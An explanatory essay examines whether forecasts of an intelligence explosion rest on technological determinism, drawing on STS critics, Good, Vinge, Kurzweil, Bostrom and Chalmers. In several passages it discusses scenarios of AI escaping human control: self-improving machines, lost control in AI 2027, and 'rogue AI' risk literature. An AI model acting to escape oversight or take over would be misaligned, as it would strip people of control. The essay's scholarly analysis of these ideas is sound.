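# Technological determinism and forecasts of an intelligence explosion: the critics' case and the replies

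## What do critics mean by technological determinism, and what is an intelligence explosion?

Technological determinism is a family of claims that technology follows its own course and that it shapes society more than society shapes it. An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which AI systems design better AI systems, so that capability grows ever faster. Critics often charge the idea's proponents with technological determinism. Proponents here are people who think an intelligence explosion is likely enough to plan for, whether they hope for it or fear it. The critics come mostly from science and technology studies (STS), a field in which sociologists, historians, philosophers and anthropologists study how people make and use science and technology. They argue that forecasts of an intelligence explosion treat technology as following its own course and leave out the people, firms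 and governments that direct it.

Whether the charge is fair depends on what "determinism" means, and writers have used the word in several senses. The argument about determinism is older than AI forecasting, and most of its standard examples are mills, bicycles and power stations.

### A critic's word

Hardly anyone claims to be a technological determinist. The political theorist Langdon Winner stated the strongest form of the doctrine as two hypotheses: that the technical base of a society is the fundamental condition affecting everything else in it, and that changes in technology are the most important single source of social change. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he found very few thinkers willing to defend both. One he cited was the anthropologist Leslie White, who divided culture into three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems in the middle and philosophy on top.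 White held that the lower layers determine the upper ones.

In STS, the word became more of an accusation. In *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, Paragas and Lin list the usual complaints that the idea is reductionist, ahistorical and simplistic, then defend it as more complex than its critics allow. They place technological determinism and its opposite, social determinism, on a continuum.

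Critics object to technological determinism partly on empirical grounds. Historians who traced the origins of particular machines kept finding patrons, markets and quarrels where a determinist would expect technical necessity. Critics also object on political grounds, because if technology moves by itself, nobody has to answer for it. Winner gives the example of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who told the Nuremberg court that nothing could stop "unleashed technology and science" from finishing the destruction of mankind. In his memoirs, Speer offered modern technology as a partial excuse for the regime's crimes. Winner thought the excuse intelligible but unjustifiable. He also quotes Seymour Melman, a critic of the American arms industry, who objected that men may be captives, but only of other men, and that talk of a runaway weapons system distracts from the officials who run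 it.

Critics now raise the same worry about AI. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that even if technology does not drive history, influential people's belief that it does has real consequences.

### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

The economist Heilbroner (1967) gave one of the clearest defences of a determinist thesis in *Do Machines Make History?*, though he spent much of the essay qualifying it. He began with Marx's aphorism that the hand-mill produces feudal society and the steam-mill capitalism. This led him to ask whether technology develops in a fixed order and whether a given technology imposes a particular kind of society.

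On the order of inventions Heilbroner was bold. Technical advance follows "one and only one grand avenue", he wrote. A society cannot reach the steam-mill without first passing through the hand-mill, or master hydroelectric power before steam, or nuclear power before electricity. He offered three pieces of evidence:

- Different inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they work along a common frontier of knowledge.
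- Technology makes few leaps. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700.
- Technical progress seems predictable in outline. Many scientists, he ventured, would be willing to say in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

Heilbroner said that this fell well short of proof, and he looked for underlying causes. One was the stock of knowledge, since people can hardly build what nobody understands. The other was the practical competence of an age. Hero of Alexandria devised a steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. An engine that does useful work needs large, reasonably accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit one. Many other industries must also adapt their products to a new machine, which takes specialised trades and accumulated capital. Heilbroner considered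 Charles Babbage's calculator a machine invented too early.

Heilbroner's evidence supports less than the phrase "grand avenue" suggests. Nuclear power has to come after electricity, but that doesn't mean a society with electricity will go on to build reactors. Simultaneous invention is also ambiguous, because two inventors may share a market or a war as easily as a body of knowledge. Heilbroner cites the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan's count of 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth, and takes the clustering as a sign that inventions do not arrive at random. But strong demand could equally explain why there are so many solutions, in which case the order comes from what people want.

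Heilbroner was more cautious about the effects of technology on society. A steam-powered factory needs semi-skilled workers who keep the machine's hours, and intricate production needs more supervision. To that extent, the machinery imposes a pattern on society. But the Soviet Union used much the same machinery as the capitalist countries under a different system of ownership, so Heilbroner remarked that Marx would have been nearer the truth had he named the industrial manager instead of the capitalist. He said the computer would bring the technician and the bureaucrat, but declined to say whether it would bring the capitalist or the commissar. He called this position "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from William James.

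Then he listed what he had left out. Some societies pursue invention and others do not. Rewards and public policy steer the direction of research. Manufacture with interchangeable parts began in France and then, independently, in England, and it failed to take root in either place for want of government interest or a market; it succeeded in the United States, where the government backed it, labour was dear and no guild traditions stood in the way. Most damaging to any universal doctrine, Heilbroner gave determinism itself a date. Technology looks like an impersonal force, he argued, in a period of "high capitalism and low socialism", when markets have released technical change and public means of guiding it are still rudimentary. On that account the apparent independence of technology is a result of social arrangements and could end with them. (Allan Dafoe has since defended a version of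 determinism on related grounds, military and economic competition.)

### Technology out of control

Winner used "autonomous technology" as a general label for every view that technology has somehow escaped human control. He conceded that the idea looks bizarre on its face, and asked why so many level-headed people had held it. His list runs from Thomas Carlyle to Kurt Vonnegut. He also quotes the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who wrote that the spread of technical civilisation had gone far beyond any control through human forces.

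The French sociologist Jacques Ellul held the starkest version, that technique, his word for the whole body of rational methods, had become autonomous and obeyed its own laws. Winner explains "autonomous" through Immanuel Kant, for whom a will is autonomous when it follows moral laws it gives itself, and heteronomous when outside laws, such as the laws of nature, rule it. One would expect human will to be the outside law that rules technology. If technology is autonomous, human will does not rule it, and Ellul accepted that human beings have no autonomy left where technique has gained its own.

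Winner did not endorse the strong doctrine. Climate, geography, religion, markets and politics all shape a society, and he knew of no method that could show technology outweighs them. Societies also shape their technology. Japanese tools, for example, differ from Italian tools that do the same job. But he thought scholars who made these objections and then dropped the subject were discarding something true.

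The ideas Winner wanted to keep do not require technology to have a will. Drawing on Marx, he argued that each generation inherits machines and productive methods that it did not choose and that limit what it can do next. People also adopt a device for one purpose and then live with effects that nobody intended. Winner named a further mechanism "reverse adaptation", which the audio publisher Mars Hill Audio summarizes as people adjusting their ends to suit the technical means they have. For example, people in a city built for cars come to treat the smooth flow of cars as a goal. All of these effects can be strong, but they involve human decisions at every step.

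In 1990, the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three meanings of technological determinism. On the *normative* account, people lose control of technology because they let standards of efficiency and productivity crowd out political and ethical judgement. On the *unintended consequences* account, they lose control because nobody can foresee all the effects of what they build. On the much more demanding *nomological* account, technology can develop in only one way, given the past and the laws of nature, and society has to adapt to whatever comes.

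Bimber thought that only the nomological account counted as determinism, because the other two leave human agency intact. Under the normative account, people could in principle restore other standards of judgement. Under the account based on unintended consequences, people with poor foresight are still free to choose, even if they choose badly. By this strict test Marx was not a technological determinist, which was Bimber's main point. Heilbroner's essay comes close to meeting the test because it describes a single path of invention, but it falls short because it allows that societies can decide whether to follow that path.

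### The bicycle and the chemical plant

Social constructivism is the view that social groups, their interests and their interpretations settle which form a technology takes. It became famous in STS through the example of the bicycle, which Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used in a 1984 paper.

Pinch and Bijker traced the bicycle's early designs to the different problems of different groups. Young athletic men in the 1870s liked the high-wheeler, which had pedals fixed to an enormous front wheel, partly because its danger let them show off. Many women and older men found it unsafe because a rider could pitch over the front wheel, and a long skirt made it almost unusable. Manufacturers responded with many designs, including tricycles, most of which did not last. The history looks something like Heilbroner's avenue when it is told backwards from the modern machine, as a series of improvements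 from the high-wheeler to the low "safety" bicycle with a chain, and then to air-filled tyres.

The air tyre shows the mechanism best. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, which sporting cyclists did not consider a problem, and many people thought the fat tyre looked ridiculous. Then riders with air tyres began to win races, and sporting cyclists came to see the tyre as a way to go faster. By the late 1890s the low-wheeled bicycle with air tyres had displaced its rivals. Pinch and Bijker concluded that engineering merit alone did not determine which design won, because the groups had not agreed on what a bicycle should be good at.

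This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that events had to happen the way they did, but it is weaker as a general theory. The air tyre was fast whatever racing cyclists thought of it, and results on the track changed their minds. The dispute also concerned which bicycle people would ride, which leaves open whether some pedal-driven two-wheeler was likely to appear anyway once workshops could make light wheels and chains. A constructivist account of the form a technology takes is therefore compatible with a determinist account of its arrival.

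Thomas P. Hughes, a historian of electric power, took a middle position, which he called technological momentum, in which the direction of influence changes over time. People can shape a young technology fairly easily. As it grows, it gathers factories, capital, trained engineers, regulations and customers, until it forms a large sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, organisations and rules that make it work, and becomes hard to redirect. An observer would therefore see society driving technology at the start and technology driving society later.

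Hughes first worked out the idea of momentum by studying the German chemical industry. The firm BASF learned high-pressure chemistry in order to make ammonia, and then needed further uses for its plant and specialists. It turned them to methanol and then to making petrol from coal. By 1933 IG Farben, the combine that had absorbed BASF, had spent a great deal of money on synthetic petrol that could not compete on price, and it signed an agreement under which the Nazi government guaranteed a market. Hughes treated the momentum of the technology as one of the things that drew the firm towards the regime. Momentum in this sense makes one choice much easier than another, but people still make the choice, as IG Farben's managers did when they signed the contract.

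### Good's argument of 1965

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from a different world. I. J. Good was a British statistician, and Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the core of the argument in one short paragraph. Taken a step at a time it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
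2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

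The first three steps are true almost by definition, but the fourth needs further assumptions, despite Good's "unquestionably". It moves from what the machine could do to what would happen, which requires someone to set the machine to the task or the machine to take it up unasked. Good had read a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better model for fear of losing its job, and he answered that such a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. The fourth step also requires each round of design to improve the machine enough to carry out the next, even if the next is harder. Good gives no argument for this in the paragraph. The loop, in which AI does the research that improves AI, is now called recursive self-improvement.

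The proviso in the fifth step matters for the charge of determinism because it makes the benefit depend on control, which Good did not take for granted. Popular quotations sometimes omit it. Gizmodo, for instance, replaced it with an ellipsis. Without the proviso, Good seems to promise that machines will take over the work of invention and that all will be well. He opened the essay by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but a few paragraphs later he allowed that its value could be positive or negative and that the human race might become redundant.

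Good separately estimated the chance that such a machine would be built. In his conclusions he called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but its failure does not affect the five steps, because they concern what would follow if the machine existed.

Good also knew that someone would have to pay for the machine. He proposed measuring its value in units of John Maynard Keynes, whose worth to the world another economist had put at £100 billion or more. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million such units, but doubted that funders would advance more than a thousandth of one unit. He hoped that by about 1980 people and computers working closely together would do things impressive enough to attract large grants. An STS critic can fairly say that society appears here mainly as a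 source of money, though Good did treat getting that money as an obstacle that might not be overcome.

In 1958, Stanislaw Ulam reported a conversation in which the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Von Neumann apparently had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, focused on the creation of superhuman intellect.

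"Singularity" is a broader and vaguer term than "intelligence explosion". Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found that every careful account of a singularity includes acceleration, superintelligence, and a discontinuity past which nobody can foresee events. In some of these accounts, superintelligence comes from enhancing human beings. That is not an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, because no machine has to design its successor. Later proponents have mostly kept Good's mechanism but been less certain than he was. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that people "may" create human-level AI this century and that an intelligence explosion "may" follow shortly after. Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, however, have at times used the language of inevitability.

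### Four claims under one name

A critic who calls a forecast of this kind deterministic may be objecting to any of four claims:

1. Technical change follows its own logic.
2. A given technology is bound to arrive.
3. Technology dictates social outcomes.
4. The machine itself acts autonomously.

This sorting is editorial and doesn't come from any single author. The later sections use it because the claims are largely independent, so evidence against one often doesn't affect the others.

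The claim that technical change follows its own logic is different from the claim that a technology is certain to arrive. In Heilbroner's sequence, some technologies must come before others, but a society that loses interest in invention can stop at any point. Conversely, someone may believe that a technology is certain to arrive for wholly social reasons, such as several rich governments wanting it badly and distrusting one another. That person makes a strong prediction without attributing any inner logic to technology. The history of the bicycle is evidence against the idea that technical logic fixes the form of a machine, but it does not help much in predicting whether governments will build something they all want.

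A forecast can also treat the arrival of an intelligence explosion as inevitable without treating its outcome as inevitable. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that they did not know exactly when the intelligence explosion would occur, which assumes that it will. But they did not think its consequences were fixed: "If the outcome were predetermined there would be no point in trying to intervene." The critics' charge of determinism therefore applies only to the first statement. Heilbroner's remark about the Soviet Union shows similar machinery under different systems of ownership, which counts against the claim that technology dictates outcomes but has no bearing on whether the machinery was bound to come.

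A claim of machine autonomy is different. It concerns what a particular device can do without human intervention while it runs, and an engineer can check it by running the device. The idea of such machines is ancient. In a passage that Winner discusses, Aristotle imagined shuttles that would weave by themselves, and concluded that masters would then need no slaves. Aristotle's shuttle would work without a weaver, but it would still follow its master's commands and make the cloth the master wants.

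"Autonomous" therefore has two senses in this debate. In Ellul's sense it describes technology as a whole, over decades or centuries, and means that human beings no longer direct its development. In the engineer's sense it describes a single machine at work. A driverless car has considerable machine autonomy, but a company decided to build it and a regulator can take it off the road. The nineteenth-century railway had almost none, yet it is a standard example for people who believe that technology develops outside human direction. People have confused the two senses before. Winner quotes the political theorist George Kateb scoffing at the notion that machines will develop a volition of their own and make people their servants. Winner treats this as an objection to his book, but most of the views he had collected were about technology as a historical process and didn't require any machine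 to have a volition.

The word "autonomism" adds to the confusion because it has no standard definition in this literature. Winner writes of autonomous technology and Ellul of autonomous technique. The word is most useful in a narrow sense, as the claim that technical change follows its own logic outside human control. This claim is only part of technological determinism, and it is unrelated to the Italian political movement called autonomism.

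Good's argument is awkward for the critics because it connects the two senses of autonomy. If machines took over the design of machines, and nobody could or would stop them, technical change would proceed without human direction, much as Ellul said it already did. But in Good's argument that condition begins with a particular machine, and people control everything that happens before the machine exists, including the decision to pay for it.

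## Do forecasters say that an intelligence explosion is inevitable?

Some of the best-known forecasters have called an intelligence explosion "inevitable" or used a similar word. Others have given only probabilities or named conditions that must hold first. A forecaster who says that it will probably happen if investment continues leaves open the possibility that people could prevent it, while one who says that it will happen whatever anyone does rules that out. The critics' charge of determinism therefore has to be checked against each forecaster's own words.

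In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call people "transformationalists" if they think that continued AI development will profoundly change society. *Strong* transformationalists think the change is certain, while *weak* ones think it is probable. The categories don't depend on whether the change would be good or bad, so an enthusiast and a person who fears human extinction can fall into the same one.

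Their classes can include people who don't believe in an intelligence explosion. The change they have in mind comes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks. Someone could expect AGI to transform society without accepting Good's argument that machines will design ever better machines. They sort the sceptics in a similar way. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology over the long term. Weak sceptics are willing to predict it but expect slower growth.

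### Vinge's condition

Fisher and Severini count Vernor Vinge as a strong transformationalist. They trace the claim of inevitability to a short 1983 piece in which he held that the technical route to the singularity could not yet be predicted and was "not important". Vinge himself describes that piece less solemnly in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, calling it his first "fling" at the subject in print. He also lists a 2007 talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

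In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge had already conceded that the singularity might not happen "at all", although he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a computer company, where most participants thought that computers would match the raw power of a brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the hardware of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex machines, and nothing would ever "wake up".

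Vinge then wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", the sentence that best supports the critics. Although he doubted whether machines could think, he was sure that people would build thinking machines if they could. They would go on even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He therefore called the singularity an "inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible.

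The label "strong" only partly fits Vinge. He was not certain that the event would happen, but he was certain that human choice could not prevent it, which is the claim that critics of determinism object to. Still, his argument is about human behavior. He thought that technology advances because people want to beat one another, whereas Ellul thought that technique obeyed its own laws. To refute Vinge, a critic would have to examine how rivals behave, especially whether they have ever managed to hold back.

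### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most elaborate case for certainty. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued in roughly these steps:

1. An evolutionary process uses the most capable methods from one stage to create the next stage, so its rate of progress grows exponentially.
2. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the rate of growth itself begins to grow exponentially.
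3. Technology is an evolutionary process, and it continues biological evolution.
4. Any particular method, which he calls a paradigm, sooner or later exhausts its potential. Innovators then move to a new paradigm, and exponential growth continues.

Last, Kurzweil answers the objection that no exponential trend lasts. He accepts that a single paradigm follows an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off as the method nears its limit, but he denies that the whole sequence of paradigms levels off. As evidence, he plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the computing speed that $1,000 would buy. The machines belonged to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his reckoning, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950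 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He argues that each S-curve takes off as the last levels out, so that together they trace an exponential. He predicted that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019, but he expected three-dimensional circuits to take over and keep computing power growing.

He also gave a small mathematical model. Let *V* be computing power per unit of cost, and let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, *V* = *c*₁*W*, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power, d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*. Substituting one into the other gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, so knowledge and power both grow exponentially. He then added *N*, the world's spending on computation, and supposed that it too grows exponentially. Knowledge now accumulates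 at the rate d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*, and growth is doubly exponential, which means that the exponent itself grows exponentially. (The solution he printed has time squared in the exponent, which gives slower growth than that, but his equations do lead to a double exponential.)

A critic can dispute the constant *c*₂, which implies that a given amount of computation always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however advanced the machines already are. Fisher and Severini cite economists who estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which suggests that ideas get harder to find. The critic from STS will be more interested in *N*, because everything that investors, firms and governments decide about computing enters the model through *N*, and Kurzweil made *N* depend only on time. No slump, war or ban can alter it, so the complaint that forecasters leave people out is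 literally true of this model.

Although his equations leave people out, Kurzweil wrote that every point on his curves stands for "an intense human drama of innovation and competition". He found it remarkable that such chaotic processes produced such smooth trends. He named "economic imperative" as the main force behind technology. At his own speech-recognition company, he said, each slightly more intelligent version of the software was worth more and sold better than the last, while some competitors that fell behind went out of business. He argued that stopping this progression would require us to "repeal capitalism" and every kind of economic competition, and he concluded that nothing would stop it. Heilbroner had also tied the apparent independence of technology to capitalism, but he concluded that this independence might end when social arrangements changed.

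Some of Kurzweil's other language has little to do with economics. In the 2001 essay, he wrote of "the inevitable emergence of computers" that would match the human brain and then vastly exceed it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he called the Singularity the "destiny of the human-machine civilization" and gave one part the heading "The Inevitability of a Transformed Future". In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he anticipated the time when "the technology itself takes full control of its own progression". He also extends the law, as Fisher and Severini point out, back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a universe saturated with intelligence, a scale at which human decisions about research budgets hardly matter.

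Kurzweil anticipated this objection in 2001, writing that words like "destiny" are observations about the end result and "not the basis for these predictions", which come from his study of how technology grows. This is a fair defence of his method, since his argument does rest on feedback and money, but he states his conclusion with just as much certainty. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) presents his law as an attempt to prove the Singularity "not just likely but inevitable", and his own wording supports that reading.

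Kurzweil's best-known opponent on growth curves is Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data on complexity Kurzweil had used. Modis argued that anything subject to competition has natural limits, and that Kurzweil had mistaken the steep middle of one large S-curve for an endless exponential. Kurzweil replied that they differed only over how long the curve would take to level off. Fisher and Severini, who recount the exchange, think Modis trusts his S-curve much as Kurzweil trusts his exponential. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected the share of users to settle at about 72%, though he called the figure notional. In the United States the share is now around 92% and still rising. So someone can reject the singularity and still believe that technical change follows a fixed curve.

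### Altman and Suleyman

Fisher and Severini also class two heads of AI businesses as strong transformationalists, on thinner evidence. One is Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote the 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything". They quote his claim that "technological progress follows an exponential curve", and they put his words "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable" together in their own sentence about the future he expects. "Unstoppable" does fit the strong position, but they quote so little that a reader cannot tell whether Altman applied the word only to the change or also to the good outcome. Someone who believes that the change is coming but that its benefits depend on good policy is much less of a determinist than someone who believes that both are assured.

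The other is Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, who was running Microsoft's AI division when Fisher and Severini wrote. In their paraphrase of his book *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman has no doubt that exponential growth will continue. They say he sometimes treats this growth as a property of technology itself and elsewhere explains it by demand, production costs and the incentives of inventors and chief executives. They conclude that he has turned technology into "a Promethean monolith living out its own inevitable fate".

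That verdict fits only the passages where Suleyman describes technology as growing by itself. In the others, he is certain because of what he expects buyers and sellers to do. Fisher and Severini report both kinds of explanation but judge him by the first.

### Bostrom and the expert surveys

Fisher and Severini's example of a weak transformationalist is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In 2009, Bostrom wrote that what he calls "posthumanity" requires current trends in technology to continue and superintelligence to be technically feasible. Fisher and Severini say he thought both conditions would probably hold but neither was guaranteed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and turned to surveys of experts instead. According to Fisher and Severini, he concluded that human-level machine intelligence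 is likely by the middle of the century, if not "considerably sooner", and that superintelligence might follow soon after. The words "likely" and "might" are theirs, but even in their paraphrase he does not claim certainty.

Fisher and Severini nevertheless argue that Bostrom never got away from the ideas he rejected. They say that belief in a coming singularity was widespread among AI researchers at the time and probably shaped the dates they gave. When Bostrom reported those dates as expert opinion, the belief acquired "an air of scientific credibility" and readers could no longer see where it came from. Fisher and Severini point out that people who answer a survey about the arrival of AGI are likely to take AGI seriously already, as Bostrom and his co-author Vincent Müller acknowledged. They add that only 31% of those invited to the more recent survey replied, and that about 68% of the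 respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators.

These are good reasons to distrust the dates, but they are weaker evidence about where the dates came from. A researcher at a conference on AGI might expect human-level machines because of Kurzweil's curves or because of a recent success in the laboratory, and a response rate doesn't show which. To show that singularitarian ideas produced the forecasts, Fisher and Severini would need the respondents' reasons, or a comparison with researchers who had nothing to do with the conferences. They offer neither, and say only that the influence was "possibly overrepresented" in the surveys.

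Even if the critics are right, Bostrom would only have relied on a biased sample and settled on too high a probability or too early a date. A better survey could correct that mistake, and he would still be giving a probability rather than claiming certainty.

Other proponents, including Muehlhauser and Salamon, have been at least as cautious as Bostrom. In his version of the argument, the philosopher David Chalmers allowed for "defeaters", his term for anything that would stop the process, including a human decision not to build the systems.

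### A review of 81 papers

A few famous forecasters may not be typical. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions across the academic literature on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of scholarly publications, and found 233 records. They removed 45 duplicates, screened the other 188 by abstract and kept 110 for closer reading, during which they dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria. At least two of the three authors read each of the remaining 81 papers, using a shared coding sheet.

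Bareis and colleagues asked how each paper defined AI, how it handled time and probability, and what it said about the material, institutional and economic conditions that AI development depends on. Nearly every paper left out these conditions, including chips, server farms, investment and politics, and took a steady increase in capability as given. Bareis and colleagues read this as a sign of "a technological determinist worldview". They name a few exceptions, including Thorstad, who argued that any route to better AI will run into resource limits and the laws of physics, and Leggett, who compared an AI out of control to a corporate market that already manipulates people to earn a return on capital.

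An author who leaves something out may not be denying it. A paper about how to restrain a dangerous machine can ignore chip factories, just as a paper about treating burns can ignore faulty wiring. The omission is more serious when an author gives a date or a rate of progress, because both depend on money and hardware. The finding therefore counts more against papers that make forecasts than against those that ask what would happen if such a machine existed.

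Bareis and colleagues also found that probability calculations were "very widespread". Several papers cited a survey by Grace and colleagues, in which experts on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. Another author, Turchin, put the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5%. Bareis and colleagues object that such figures seem more precise and objective than they are. They may well be right, but someone who gives an event a 5% chance does not think it inevitable.

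Other authors in the corpus wrote more categorically. Dung argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Jilk described an intelligence explosion as "an inexorable process of increases in that intelligence", but his process begins only after someone has created an AI with enough capability and the right drives. He does not say in that passage that anyone is bound to create one.

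Bareis and colleagues are also inconsistent about what the papers treat as autonomous. In their main text, they say it is AI *development*, which would make the papers examples of autonomism. But their summary table lists *AI* itself, which might mean only machine autonomy.

It is hard to tell how common the determinist papers are, because Bareis and colleagues use phrases such as "many papers" and "almost no contribution" instead of giving a count for each finding. The 81 papers also include work by critics of the whole idea, so they are not a sample of proponents.

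The exclusions are a bigger problem. Bareis and colleagues chose peer-reviewed work because they expected it to have passed closer scrutiny, although they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. The review therefore leaves out Kurzweil's and Bostrom's books, as well as the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute called for an immediate six-month pause in the training of AI systems. The letter warned of minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and its signatories evidently thought that people could pause the work, at least temporarily. The search terms, which included "human extinction" and "rogue AI", favoured authors who fear AI over those who look forward to it. The review also contains nothing published after September 2024. It is reasonable evidence of how people write in one academic literature, but it omits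 most of the forecasts that people argue about.

### Certain to arrive, open in its results

Forecasters who treat the arrival of superhuman AI as certain often deny that its results are predetermined. Yudkowsky and colleagues took this position in 2010, as Vinge had earlier in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Right after calling the singularity inevitable, Vinge wrote that "we are the initiators". He said that small things trigger even the largest avalanche, and that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" so that events turn out less harmful. Kurzweil called technology a double-edged sword and said that the story of the twenty-first century "has not yet been written".

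*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings, which split when a committee at a fictional AI company decides whether to slow down. People keep control in one ending and lose it in the other, but superintelligent AI arrives in both. Kokotajlo and his colleagues offered the scenario as a best guess about how events might go, so they were not claiming that either ending had to happen.

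This mixed position is consistent, though it can look muddled. Someone can believe that society has no say in whether the machine appears but a great deal of say in what it does, just as people who are sure that a river will flood can still decide where to build their houses.

Forecasters who are sure that superhuman AI will arrive argue that competition will defeat every attempt at restraint. If so, competition should also defeat attempts to build restraint into the AI's design. Vinge himself made this argument when he rejected a proposal to build rules of conduct into superhuman machines. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machines less able, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous ones. A few paragraphs later he claimed that people have the freedom to set initial conditions, but he did not explain why competition would not remove that freedom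 too. His main suggestion was to put more work into "intelligence amplification", which meant better interfaces and teams of people and computers, such as mixed teams at chess tournaments. He had hoped that this would be a clearly safer route, but by the end he was sure only that the proposals "should be considered".

Kurzweil gives a better answer with what he called fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up particular dangerous technologies within a field. He called giving up a whole field, such as nanotechnology, "untenable", because it would drive the research underground, into less responsible hands. His example of the fine-grained kind was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, an organisation founded by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, under which nanotechnologists would agree not to develop physical devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. A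 firm that gives up one dangerous design loses much less than a country that gives up the whole field, because the firm keeps most of its business. So even if competition determines whether people build a technology, they could still be free to rule out its worst forms.

That makes the mixed position consistent, but it weakens the claim of inevitability. Whether people can refuse a technology then depends on what they would lose by refusing, which can change. An accident or a treaty that also binds a country's rivals might make refusal more attractive. The forecaster also has to explain why competing developers could make superhuman AI safe but could not decline to build it. If making it safe put them at a large disadvantage, the same reasoning would make a bad outcome as certain as the AI's arrival.

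Forecasts that give a date raise a further problem. Bostrom has conjectured that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide, so long as development does not stop. His conjecture has no date, so it is compatible with a very long delay, but Vinge's expectation of superhuman intelligence by 2030 is not. Anyone who thinks that people can influence the outcome must accept that they have some influence over the date too, because testing a system before release, or withholding it until it is safe, takes time.

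## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion depend on determinism?

The most careful version of the argument, from Chalmers, does not depend on determinism. He concluded that machines far more intelligent than people will exist unless something prevents their construction, and he counted a decision not to build them as one of the things that could prevent it. The argument can still become deterministic if a writer drops that condition, or if a model of AI progress holds constant something that people decide.

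Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) lists an "Explosion thesis" and an "Inevitability thesis" as separate claims, each with its own arguments. Someone can accept that AI would improve itself rapidly once it passed a certain level and still doubt that anyone will develop it to that level.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reserved the term "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human being. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

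1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

The time limits are loose. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. He distrusted forecasts based on hardware trends because he thought finding the right software was the harder problem.

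He defends the first premise in two ways. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave intelligently. The evolutionary argument is that if a blind process produced human intelligence, people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck, and nobody would be around to notice the many planets where it failed to evolve. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers accepted that doubts like this one made the evolutionary argument secondary.

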